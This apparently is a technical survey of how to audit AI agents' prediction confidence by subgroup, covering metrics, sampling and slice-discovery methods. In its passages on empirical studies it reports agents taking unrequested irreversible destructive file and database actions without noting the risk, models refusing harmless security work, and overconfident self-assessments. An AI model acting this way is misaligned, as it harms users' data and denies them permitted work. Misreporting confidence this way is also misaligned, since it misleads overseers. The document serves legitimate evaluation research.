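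Of the six measures, the high-confidence error rate is the closest to the harm an operator cares about. In the running example, at a threshold of 0.90, it is 5% for read-only actions, 20% for named-object actions and 60% for spillover actions. But if every spillover prediction had a confidence of 0.89 instead, none would count towards the rate, although the overconfidence would be almost the same. Reports should therefore give the number of predictions above the threshold beside the rate.

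AUROC needs particular care because the pooled value can be higher than the value in every group, as it was (0.74 against 0.5) when the three slices received their correct confidences. In the running example, AUROC compares 9 million pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The two predictions come from different slices in 62% of these pairs, and both come from the spillover slice in only 0.7%. The pooled figure therefore barely reflects how well confidence ranks predictions within the spillover slice. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled AUROC as a headline figure for this reason.

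The pooled AUROC can also be lower than the AUROC in every group. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that ranks perfectly within each group but uses a different range of values in each. With three equally common groups, its pooled AUROC is 0.67. They also compared 35 uncertainty methods on 11,019 saved answers from a language model. In 239 comparisons, one method beat the other on all four tasks, but in 66 of these the losing method had the higher pooled AUROC under some mix of the tasks. Many such reversals depended on how the answers were graded, and all 66 disappeared when they put each method's scores on a common scale across tasks.

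AUROC within a group is often very imprecise because its precision depends on how many examples the group has of the rarer outcome. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), small language models answered 200 trivia questions each and got 5 to 12 right. The 95% intervals for AUROC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, too wide to identify the best method for detecting errors.

A system can also express uncertainty with a prediction set, a set of possible effects that should contain the real one in, say, 90% of cases. If the sets contained the real effect for 95% of read-only actions, 80% of named-object actions and 40% of spillover actions, overall coverage would be exactly 90%. Fitting the sets separately in each group can correct these differences, but a system can also reach high coverage by giving sets too large to be useful. When Yao and colleagues fitted sets separately for each language, English's lead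 in the share of single-option sets grew on one of the models.

### A warning signal that works on average

All 10,000 predictions in the running example have a confidence of 0.90, so the operator can't use confidence to tell which are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the operator adds a second signal by generating several forecasts of each action with the world model and flagging the action when the forecasts differ.

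| Slice | Errors | Errors flagged | Share flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 400 | 320 | 80% | 80 |
| Named-object | 300 | 210 | 70% | 90 |
| Spillover | 300 | 30 | 10% | 270 |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 56% | 440 |

The signal catches 56% of errors overall but only 10% of those in the worst group. Spillover actions account for 30% of all errors and 61% of the missed ones. This pattern is plausible because forecasts that all omit the same broken links agree with each other.

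Summarising these results in one number requires choosing how to weight the groups. Weighting each group by its number of errors gives the pooled 56%. Weighting by the number of predictions gives 75%, because read-only actions dominate, and a simple average of the three rates gives 53%. None of these is close to 10%. A simple average also counts a group with five errors as much as one with 400, so noise in the small group can shift the result.

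The pooled figure also depends on how often each kind of action occurs. Suppose the operator moves the agent to a busier shared drive, where 55% of actions are read-only, 15% named-object and 30% spillover. Even if nothing changes within the groups, the share of errors flagged drops from 56% to 26%. Someone watching only the pooled figure might conclude that the signal had stopped working, when in fact it was already poor at catching errors on spillover actions before the move.

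These figures don't measure false alarms. A signal that flags every action catches 100% of errors in every group, so the report should also give the share of correct predictions flagged.

### How many records each group needs

Grading often takes human time, so an auditor may be able to check only a sample. For a proportion p observed in n independent records, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

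For the spillover slice, where 40% of predictions are correct, it gives these ranges.

| Records graded | Correct | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 23% to 59% |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 500 | 200 | 36% to 44% |

Even 25 records are enough to show that a confidence of 0.90 is far too high here, but they are too few to choose a corrected confidence or to tell whether a later version of the agent is better.

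A random sample of 500 from the 10,000 predictions would contain about 400 read-only actions, 75 named-object actions and 25 spillover actions. Sampling about 167 records from each slice instead reduces the standard error of spillover accuracy from 9.8 points to 3.8. The auditor must then weight each slice by its share of the 10,000 predictions when estimating overall accuracy, since the unweighted average of the sample would be about 72% instead of 90%.

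Equal sampling makes the overall estimate less precise. In this example the standard error rises only from 1.2 points to 1.4, but the loss can be much larger. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5 with 200 graded answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The typical error in estimated overall accuracy was 4.56 points with equal sampling and 2.46 when each group's sample was proportional to its size. A sensible compromise is to guarantee every group a minimum sample and distribute the rest in proportion to group size.

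The relevant sample size also depends on the measure. For the share of errors flagged, it is the number of errors, not the number of records. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, makes this point about detection rates in general. Fifty spillover records contain about 30 errors, and if the signal flags three of them, the interval runs from 3% to 26%. More accurate groups need larger samples to yield 30 errors, about 150 records for the named-object group and 600 for the read-only group.

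All these intervals assume independent records, and records from one task are often correlated. It is therefore better to add tasks than to repeat them. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N attempts at each,

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M.

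In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. With 500 runs, ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would give a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, while one attempt at each of 500 tasks would give 2.1. Even unlimited attempts at the 50 tasks would only reduce the standard error to 3.7 points.

### Abstaining can widen the gap between groups

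An operator who finds a weak group might raise the confidence threshold for all actions. This usually improves average accuracy among the predictions that remain, but it can help the weak group least or even lower its accuracy.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measured how each group's accuracy changed on five image and text datasets as the confidence threshold for answering rose. On MultiNLI, raising the threshold until the model answered only half the inputs increased accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose. On the other three datasets, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

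To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which equals its confidence if it is correct and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is scaled so that 0 means a 50% probability. A threshold removes predictions with margins near zero, whether positive or negative. Most of the remaining predictions are correct in a strong group, but in a weak group margins are lower across the whole distribution, and many of the remaining predictions are confident errors.

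Suppose, for example, that the margins in two slices are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that 80% of named-object predictions and 40% of spillover predictions are correct. A threshold of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, raises accuracy on named-object actions from 80% to 93% but lowers it on spillover actions from 40% to 32%. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including normal ones, a higher threshold always raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and always lowers it in one that starts below.

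Some of the widening could reflect differences in the groups' accuracy before any abstention. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each model with a reference that kept the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but chose them at random, without regard to group. The models did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. The problem shrank when the researchers trained models to minimise the loss of the worst group, which brought the groups' accuracies closer together before any abstention.

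Newer results are mixed. Sahoo and colleagues repeated the comparison on models that match images to text descriptions. For one model, CLIP, the error rate in the worst Waterbirds group was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference. They found no clear excess on a second dataset, NICO++, which has 60 object categories in six kinds of setting. A different confidence score made CLIP's abstention on Waterbirds less uneven but raised the overall error rate by 2.3 points.

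Yao and colleagues found a related problem in language models. They sent 1,000 requests of the kind people make to voice assistants, each in 51 languages, to three models that return a probability for every possible intent. Software handled a request automatically if the top probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise sent it to a person. Among requests that a model classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version reached the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points. With one model, gpt-6-luna, the software handled 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones.

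The error rate among the handled requests was at most 8.2% in any language, so the main harm was extra waiting and human review rather than an increase in confident mistakes. An audit of accuracy alone would have missed this harm, and so would ECE, which did not differ detectably between English and any other language for gpt-6-luna. For this reason, the share of each group's predictions that pass the threshold is worth reporting. Confident mistakes were a bigger problem on a second task, judging how two sentences relate, where the error rate among accepted answers reached 29% in Urdu.

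Salem and colleagues studied accuracy after abstention in language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They chose one threshold meant to keep the error rate below 10%, but when the mix of easy and hard questions shifted, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. Neither study tested whether the accuracy gap itself grows with the threshold, so the evidence that Jones and colleagues' result carries over to current language models is indirect.

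### Coarse groups and intersections

Broad groups have enough data, but a failure at the intersection of two attributes can go unnoticed in them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 predictions about deletions and 1,000 about actions in shared folders, all with 0.90 confidence, and gets 900 of each right. Both groups look perfectly calibrated, but if 100 predictions belong to both and only 30 of those are correct, deletions in shared folders have an average residual of −0.60. The worst groups that Sagawa and colleagues reported were also intersections. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds showed a waterbird on land.

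The number of intersections quickly grows too large to check them all. Seven attributes with four values each give 16,384 combinations, more than the number of predictions in the running example. Most would be empty or too small to measure. Small groups may also lose the most when a system abstains, as *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues about confidence thresholds in general.

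An auditor can list every broad group and add the few intersections where they have reason to expect trouble. Deletions in shared folders are a good candidate because other people's documents may depend on the deleted files. If an intersection is below the minimum size, the auditor can either collect more records or report the broader group and mark the intersection as unmeasured.

Salem and colleagues use a similar fallback when setting thresholds. Their method tries the narrowest group first and moves to a broader one if it can't show that the narrow group's error rate is acceptable. On a set of science questions grouped by difficulty, this kept the error rate below 10% in every trial for two of the three models. But it also made one of those two, Qwen3-4B, answer fewer questions, 48% instead of 85%.

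## Where agents' predictions and confidence have been found to fail

Few studies of agents have recorded both outcomes and confidence for the same predictions. Some measured only errors, which can reveal a weak world model but not a silent failure. Others recorded confidence, but mostly that a whole run would succeed or a final answer was correct, not that a single action would have the predicted effect.

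### Reach of the action

GlobeBench, released in October 2026, has 1,632 items from software, business systems, games, mathematics and science, and customer-service dialogue. The best of the 20 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57% right, and the next best got 28.13%. There were 631 items that no model solved. Mean success was 43.49% when the action changed nothing and 5.10% when the action changed something it did not name. This gap looks like strong evidence that the second group of items is a weak slice.

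Most of that drop comes from how Saban and colleagues built the items. For some items, they measured reach by running the action and comparing the environment before and after. For the rest, they took it from the template that generated the item.

| What the action changes | Mean success | Items with measured reach | Items with declared reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.49% | 552 items, 43.49% | None |
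| One named object | 27.12% | 18 items, 49.17% | 15 items, 0.67% |
| Two or more named objects | 27.54% | 44 items, 36.93% | 15 items, 0.00% |
| At least one unnamed object | 5.10% | 24 items, 51.88% | 953 items, 3.92% |

Of the 953 items in the bottom right cell, 945 are long audits, in which the final action is a request for a long report on state built up over the whole history. One audit depends on a value that changes 49 times over 720 turns and never appears in the environment's responses. The grader also fails a report if any value in it is wrong. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each value right would pass only about 8% of reports with 50 values.

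The 5.10% figure is therefore good evidence that models lose track of hidden state over long histories, but weak evidence that they overlook side effects. On items with measured reach, success was highest for actions with unnamed effects, although 24 items are too few to rank the groups. The running example's ordering, with spillover actions worst, remains plausible but unconfirmed.

Refusals also lower the scores, because Saban and colleagues counted them as failures. Four Claude models declined 3,696 of the 32,640 requests sent to all models, nearly always because of safeguards against cyberattacks that can also block harmless security work. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items and passed 26.35% of the full set, which is about 45% of those it answered. Leaving out every missing answer raises success across all models from 19.7% to 22.3%. Refusals don't explain how success varies with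 reach, since the other 16 models also did worst on items labelled as having unnamed effects. They could still mislead an auditor, because a refusal contains no prediction. If the records count it as a wrong prediction, the world model will look weak on security-related actions.

Another apparent slice, defined by whether the action went through, showed a much smaller gap in success rates under a closer comparison. Models succeeded on 53.16% of the items where the environment returned an error or blocked the action, but on only 16.16% of those where the action went through. Almost all the error items are short and involve no change of state. Within the eleven templates that produce both kinds of item, the gap falls from 37 percentage points to 4.57.

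The same thing happened with the distance between the final action and the evidence that decides its effect. Success was 42.3% when that evidence lay within 40 turns and 11.4% when it lay further back. The gap was still 25 points among items that test the same skill, but only 1.8 points (interval −1.6 to 5.2) among items from the same template. Only 307 of the more distant items share a template with nearer ones, and in nearly all of those the evidence is at most 301 turns back, so the comparison doesn't cover the longest histories. An auditor of a real agent has no templates, but can compare actions within the same kind of task before concluding that the attribute defining the slice causes the failures.

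GlobeBench has no confidence estimates, but its saved responses show that wrong predictions often look like right ones. Just over half of the wrong answers contained at least one incorrect value, rather than missing or extra fields or free text graded as prose. When the answer had to be in a standard data format, five models, including the best two, got the format right at least 99% of the time. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the agent would craft a second charge for an item, but a quota from eleven turns earlier blocked it. The form of that answer would not have warned an operator of the error. Overconfidence on such items is therefore likely, but nobody has measured it.

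### Types of desktop action

The nearest evidence on individual types of action comes from a test of the reverse task, inferring an action from its effect. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) showed models the screen just before and just after an action and asked which of five types of action had produced the change. It measured errors but not confidence. The best F1 scores, which penalise both missed actions and false identifications, were 0.96 for clicks, 0.95 for typing, 0.75 for drags, 0.70 for scrolls and 0.66 for keyboard commands. The best model named the exact keys for only 46.4% of the keyboard commands.

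Clicks made up 70.8% of the 1,550 pairs, so a model that always answered "click" would be right that often without recognising anything else. Pillai and colleagues therefore used the simple average of the five F1 scores as their main measure. Always answering "click" scores 0.166 on this measure, while the best model scored 0.800.

Recognising an action from its effect is a different skill from predicting the effect, though both require knowing what actions do. The test may also be easier than real work. Reviewers cut the candidate pairs from 2,732 to 1,550, removing those where the second screen didn't clearly reflect a single action. That probably removed many of the actions whose effects are hardest to see, such as saving a file, which may change a single character in the title bar. Keyboard commands scored worst even after this filtering, so it makes sense for an auditor to check them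 early.

Models also miss cases where an action can't achieve its purpose, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people and language models labelled recorded desktop runs step by step. People marked the immediate goal as infeasible 15.3% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 9.7% of the time without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Feasibility is partly a matter of opinion, but two people labelling the same run agreed with each other far more than the model agreed with them.

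### Tool type

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the stated confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with and without tools. The tool was web search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. In the first set-up the model answered without tools, in the second a prompt told it to use the tool, and in the third it had also been trained with reinforcement learning to use it. Confidence is averaged over the questions the model got wrong in all three set-ups, so that each comparison covers the same questions. Each cell below gives accuracy on all questions, then average confidence on those shared errors.

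| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool by prompt | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, web search | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, web search | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

The model's confidence in its wrong answers rose when it used search and fell when it used code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Search returns noisy text that can make a wrong answer look well supported, while a program that crashes or prints an unexpected number gives the model reason to doubt its answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because every search question is factual and every code question is mathematical. Testing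 both tools on the same questions would address this. The result also comes from a single model with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind most current agents.

Confidence fell with code but was still far too high. The lowest figure in the table is 0.859, for answers that were all wrong, so a typical wrong answer would pass an operator's threshold of 0.70 in every set-up.

Search probably reduced the model's average overconfidence, even though confidence in wrong answers rose, because it made errors rarer. With search, the trained model was right on 43.1% of NQ questions, so its average overconfidence was at most 1 − 0.431 = 0.569, even if it gave every answer a confidence of 1. Without search, it was wrong 84.5% of the time. If 0.879 is typical of its confidence in those wrong answers, its average confidence was at least 0.845 × 0.879 = 0.743, even if its confidence in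 the right ones was zero, and its average overconfidence was at least 0.743 − 0.155 = 0.588. The errors that remained with search were harder to spot, so an auditor needs to check confidence in wrong answers as well as average overconfidence.

### Environment

Bouchard and Chauhan recorded confidence and outcomes for whole runs in four environments: the multi-turn part of BFCL (a tool-calling benchmark) and simulated airline, telecom and retail customer service. The table gives AUROC for the "True" or "False" form of the model's self-report.

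| Environment | Tasks | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 200 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Airline | 50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Telecom | 114 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Retail | 114 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On the airline tasks, three of the five models tended to be more confident in their failures than in their successes. A developer who tested this signal only on BFCL would miss this, because the signal looked useful there for all five models. The exact airline figures are unreliable because the rarer outcome occurred only 10 to 13 times for four of the models. Even in columns with at least 20 cases of the rarer outcome, the typical 95% interval extended about 0.10 on each side.

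Chance is unlikely to explain all the bad results. For confidence scores based on token probabilities, 91 of 240 combinations of score, model and environment had an AUROC below 0.5, and in 21 of them the whole interval around the AUROC was below 0.5. If every true value were 0.5, about six intervals would fall entirely below it by chance. The combinations share the same runs, so they aren't independent, but 21 is still well above six. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, using the first turn's score instead of the average over turns lowered AUROC from 0.725 to 0.228.

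A signal that fails in one environment can be the best one elsewhere. For Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, self-assessment had an AUROC of 0.36, while agreement on the final result across repeated runs had an AUROC of 0.87. For gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks, self-assessment had an AUROC of 0.85 and agreement had 0.34. That model succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so the agreement measure was mostly comparing failed runs with each other. The calibration of self-assessment also varied, with an ECE of 0.05 in one telecom case and as much as 0.56 elsewhere. The environments differ in rules, task difficulty and graders as well as tools, so these results can't show which difference is responsible.

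Environments can also be compared by whether agents notice their own mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal-based computer use and biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent ever acknowledged that mistake in its written reasoning. The study has no numerical confidence scores, so its evidence on overconfidence is indirect.

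In software engineering, the agents' reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistake. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, because the environment gave them less help in finding a fix that worked. In data analysis, they tended neither to notice nor to recover. Across all domains pooled, 38.5% of runs with a first mistake never acknowledged it and 69.5% never recovered. Computer use supplied 1,851 of the 2,518 runs, so these averages are a poor guide to software engineering. A coding agent that seems reliable might be less so on a project without tests, because it may have been relying on them to expose its mistakes.

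Mistakes also cluster. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The steps that follow a mistake would be a good slice for a warning if the agent had detected the mistake, but it often hasn't. In these two areas, 84.1% of the failed runs ended on a step that annotators had labelled correct.

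### Stage of the task

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports both confidence and outcomes, and it gives the clearest case of opposite errors cancelling out in an average. At every step, an agent stated the probability that its whole attempt would succeed. One experiment used 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles, with at most six steps each. The other used household tasks in ALFWorld with up to 50 steps. The table shows average residuals, where negative numbers mean overconfidence. For ALFWorld, "early" means the first ten steps and "late" the last ten.

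| Model and task | Early residual | Late residual |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | +0.096 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | −0.245 | −0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | +0.117 | −0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | −0.301 | −0.832 |

All four models moved toward overconfidence as runs went on, but only the two Qwen models began underconfident. For Qwen2.5-32B, the ECE across all steps was a moderate 0.125. Applying the same correction at every step cut it to 0.028, close to perfect, but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged because a confidence of 0.8 was adjusted the same way at step 1 as at step 6. The Gemini result is consistent with this, but its late figure comes from only 13 predictions.

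In ALFWorld, much of the drift comes from a change in which runs are still going. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 96.7% of the easiest type of task, in an average of 16.3 steps, and on 13.5% of the hardest type, in an average of 46.1. Runs still going at step 41 are therefore mostly failing ones, but the agent lowers its forecast far too little. A formula that used only the step number predicted success better than the agent did, with a Brier score of 0.168 against 0.300 and an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533. For Llama-3.1-8B, the agent's AUROC was 0.293, so an operator who stopped the runs with the lowest stated confidence would have stopped more successful runs than one who stopped the same number at random.

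The same agents also gave a confidence for each step, and it erred in the opposite direction. A step counted as correct if it didn't take the agent further from the goal. On average, Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident at all 50 steps, by 0.225 early and 0.311 late. Yet its confidence in the first wrong step of a run averaged 0.856, and Llama-3.1-8B's averaged 0.844. An auditor who looked only at the average residual for each step would see underconfidence and miss these confident mistakes.

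### Predictions about safety

Some developers use world models as guardrails that predict whether an action will break a safety rule. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven predictors on recorded runs of office-style workflows and household tasks. Each one predicted whether the current action, or one a few steps later, would be risky, and which rules it would break. The study scored these yes-or-no predictions but did not test whether any stated probability of risk was calibrated.

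Several predictors had high accuracy but low recall: they missed many of the risky actions. This can easily happen when most actions are safe. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a predictor flags 10 of those and no safe ones, its accuracy is 96% but its recall is only 20%. Models with lower accuracy sometimes had steadier recall, so a developer who picked the most accurate predictor could get one that missed more risks.

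Recall often dropped for actions beyond the current one, even when accuracy held steady. Some curves recovered at later steps. The drop is not a clean measure of how well models foresee consequences, because predicting the risk of an action three steps ahead also requires guessing what the agent will do.

A high safety score for the whole system can hide these misses, because it doesn't show that the predictions were right. With Qwen3.5-27B choosing the actions in the office-style workflows, a guardrail that blocked actions it predicted to be risky raised the safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. Replacing its explanations with irrelevant text raised the score to 88.6. Reversing its predictions, so that it blocked safe actions and allowed risky ones, raised the score to 90.1, but the task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. The safety score can rise in this case because an agent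 that gets little done also breaks few rules.

When consulting the predictor was optional, a false "no risk" forecast could itself cause harm. In one run, the agent took a zero-risk forecast as confirmation that it could publish and didn't check further. Rahman and colleagues found a related pattern when they audited agents without guardrails. They found 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files, data or databases. The task required none of them, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk beforehand. A keyword search missed 77% of these actions, so an auditor who used one to define a slice of dangerous actions would leave most of them out.

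### When overconfidence is the same everywhere

An agent can be overconfident without having a hidden slice. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then had another copy of the same model inspect each finished solution and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
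|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The gaps of 34 to 55 points are visible in the average, so finding them doesn't require slice discovery. The estimates for successful and failed solutions overlapped almost completely. Across all the ways of asking for a prediction, 62% of the predictions on failed tasks were 0.7 or higher. For GPT-5.2 Codex, a standard rescaling of the estimates cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the rescaled estimates still barely separated successful solutions from failed ones.

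The overall bias could mask differences between slices. Kaddour and colleagues did not break the results down by type of task, and with only 22 to 35 successes per model, they had too little data to search for small groups. The pattern suggests measuring and correcting the overall bias first, then looking for groups where a gap remains.

The estimates made during a run contrast with the late overconfidence in the previous experiments. When a copy of the model reviewed unfinished runs, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 0.58 a quarter of the way through to 0.17 at three quarters, below its actual success rate. GPT-5.2 Codex's fell from 0.67 to 0.47. The estimates dropped about as much in runs that later succeeded as in those that failed.

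Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies define a late step. Every run has a three-quarters point, but only long runs, most of which fail, reach step 45. Qwen2.5-32B was also overconfident near the end of HotpotQA runs in a study that measured progress as a share of the run, so the definition can't explain all of the disagreement. The models and tasks differed too, and a separate reviewer may be more willing to doubt a half-finished solution than the agent writing it. It is therefore safer to test each agent for late overconfidence than to assume it.

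### Combinations that nobody has measured

None of these studies compared an agent's confidence in an action's predicted effect with the actual effect, broken down by action and environment. The table shows how close each study came.

| Attribute | Errors about single actions | Confidence compared with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Saban and colleagues, with 86 state-changing items of measured reach | None |
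| Action type | Pillai and colleagues, for recognising past actions | None |
| Tool | None | Xuan and colleagues, for final answers |
| Environment | Rahman and colleagues, for wrong steps | Bouchard and Chauhan, for whole runs |
| Stage | Zhao and colleagues, for risk a few steps ahead | *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, for steps and whole runs |

MLE-World comes closest to the missing measurement. In it, Ko and colleagues recorded a confidence for each predicted program result, but only for one kind of action, running a program, in one kind of environment. Bouchard and Chauhan leave evaluation by action type and tool family to future work because it needs a correctness label for every step.

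The missing combinations include some of the riskiest. No study reports the accuracy of predictions at 0.90 or above for deletions in a shared folder, messages to outsiders or changes to permissions. Studies also don't show whether confidence in such predictions becomes less reliable late in a run or after the agent has relied on a search result. No study groups predictions by reversibility, although Waghmare and Sufi's classes would provide the labels.

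The required amount of data could feasibly be collected. Five action types, four environments and three confidence bands make 60 combinations, so 30 independent records for each would total 1,800, slightly more than the number of items in GlobeBench. The rare combinations would be hard to fill, because ordinary use produces thousands of confident directory listings for every confident deletion that affects someone else's files.

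## Searching for groups with high error

An auditor who measures only groups chosen in advance will miss failures in groups that nobody thought to check. Slice discovery methods propose groups to check, most often by looking for high error.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the problem formally. The inputs are a trained model, a set of held-out rows that played no part in training, the correct answer for each row, and a loss. The loss is a number for how bad a prediction is, such as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The output is a set of membership functions, each of which returns 1 for the rows in its group and 0 for the others. Every group should satisfy

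average loss inside the group > average loss outside it + ε,

where ε is a margin the auditor chooses. It should also be coherent, which means that its members share a property an expert would recognise.

Coherence is the difficult part. Without it, "all the wrong predictions" would be a perfect solution, because the membership functions can use the correct answer as well as the input. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that modern models make few mistakes on their training data, so the rows have to be held out.

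### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

If the records already have columns for action type, tool and so on, a program can search combinations of their values. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, compares the losses inside each combination with the losses of all other rows:

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).

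An effect size of 1 means the two sets of losses differ by about one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The search has four steps.

1. List every group defined by a single attribute value.
2. Keep the groups whose effect size reaches a threshold and, starting with the largest, test whether chance could explain the difference.
3. Report the groups that pass, and don't divide them any further.
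4. Add one more attribute to each group that did not pass, skip any combination that lies inside a reported group, and repeat until there are enough results.

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 predictions about two types of action (edit or delete) in two environments (private or shared folders), and each action either can be undone or is permanent. Grouping the predictions by one attribute gives 6 groups, by two gives 12, and by all three gives 8. The error rate is 5% everywhere except for deletions in shared folders, where it is 50% if the deletion can be undone and 70% if it is permanent. Overall, 10% of predictions are wrong.

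| Group | Predictions | Wrong | Effect size | SliceLine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 600 | 130 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Shared folders | 800 | 140 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Permanent actions | 350 | 50 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Deletions in shared folders | 200 | 110 | 1.30 | 3.83 |
| Permanent deletions in shared folders | 50 | 35 | 1.62 | 3.75 |

With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some of their experiments, Slice Finder reports shared folders and deletions as two separate problems. It never examines their overlap, where the high error is, and three quarters of the shared-folder group are edits with an ordinary 5% error rate. With a threshold of 0.6, no single attribute passes, so the search moves on to pairs and reports only deletions in shared folders. It's therefore worth running the search at several thresholds, which Slice Finder lets users set with a slider.

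Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that the rule against dividing reported groups can hide the worst ones. Their method has no such rule. It gives every combination a score (the last column of the table) and returns the highest:

score = α × (error rate in group / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all rows / rows in group − 1).

The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small group. By default, a group must also contain at least 32 rows or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

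The weight α needs to be well above 0.5. A group can't contain more errors than the whole dataset, so the ratio of error rates can't exceed the ratio of sizes, and at α = 0.5 no score can be above zero. Sagadeeva and Boehm list 0.5 as the default in their algorithm but use 0.95 in most of their experiments. The table also uses 0.95, and at that setting deletions in shared folders score slightly higher than permanent deletions. At 0.99, permanent deletions, the smaller group, score higher, by 5.55 to 4.37. An auditor who cares most about rare, severe failures should prefer a high α, although the results will be noisier.

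Checking every combination is feasible because the program can rule out many of them without looking at the data. Adding an attribute can only remove rows, so a group has no more rows, and no more errors, than any broader group that contains it. For example, only 10 of the 200 permanent edits are wrong, so permanent edits in private folders include at most 10 errors. No group with so few errors can score above zero here, whatever its size, so the program skips it. Permanent deletions in shared folders could have up to 40 errors in as few as 40 rows. That would score 6.10, which is higher than the best score so far, so the program has to count that group's rows. If the auditor wants only the single best group, the program can skip four of the eight three-attribute groups by the same reasoning.

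The savings are much larger on real data. On a census dataset with 14 attributes, Sagadeeva and Boehm completed the full search in at most 68 seconds, while Chung and colleagues had reported over 100 seconds for a search that stops early. On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows and 76 million attribute values, only 209 values were common enough to consider, and a cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six attributes in under 45 minutes. Correlated attributes are harder to search because combining them hardly shrinks the group, and on three datasets Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four attributes.

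Agent records will also have correlated attributes, since the tool often determines the action type and reversibility, but they are small by comparison. Seven attributes with four values each give 78,124 possible groups when any attribute can be left unspecified, and a computer can check them all on 10,000 rows.

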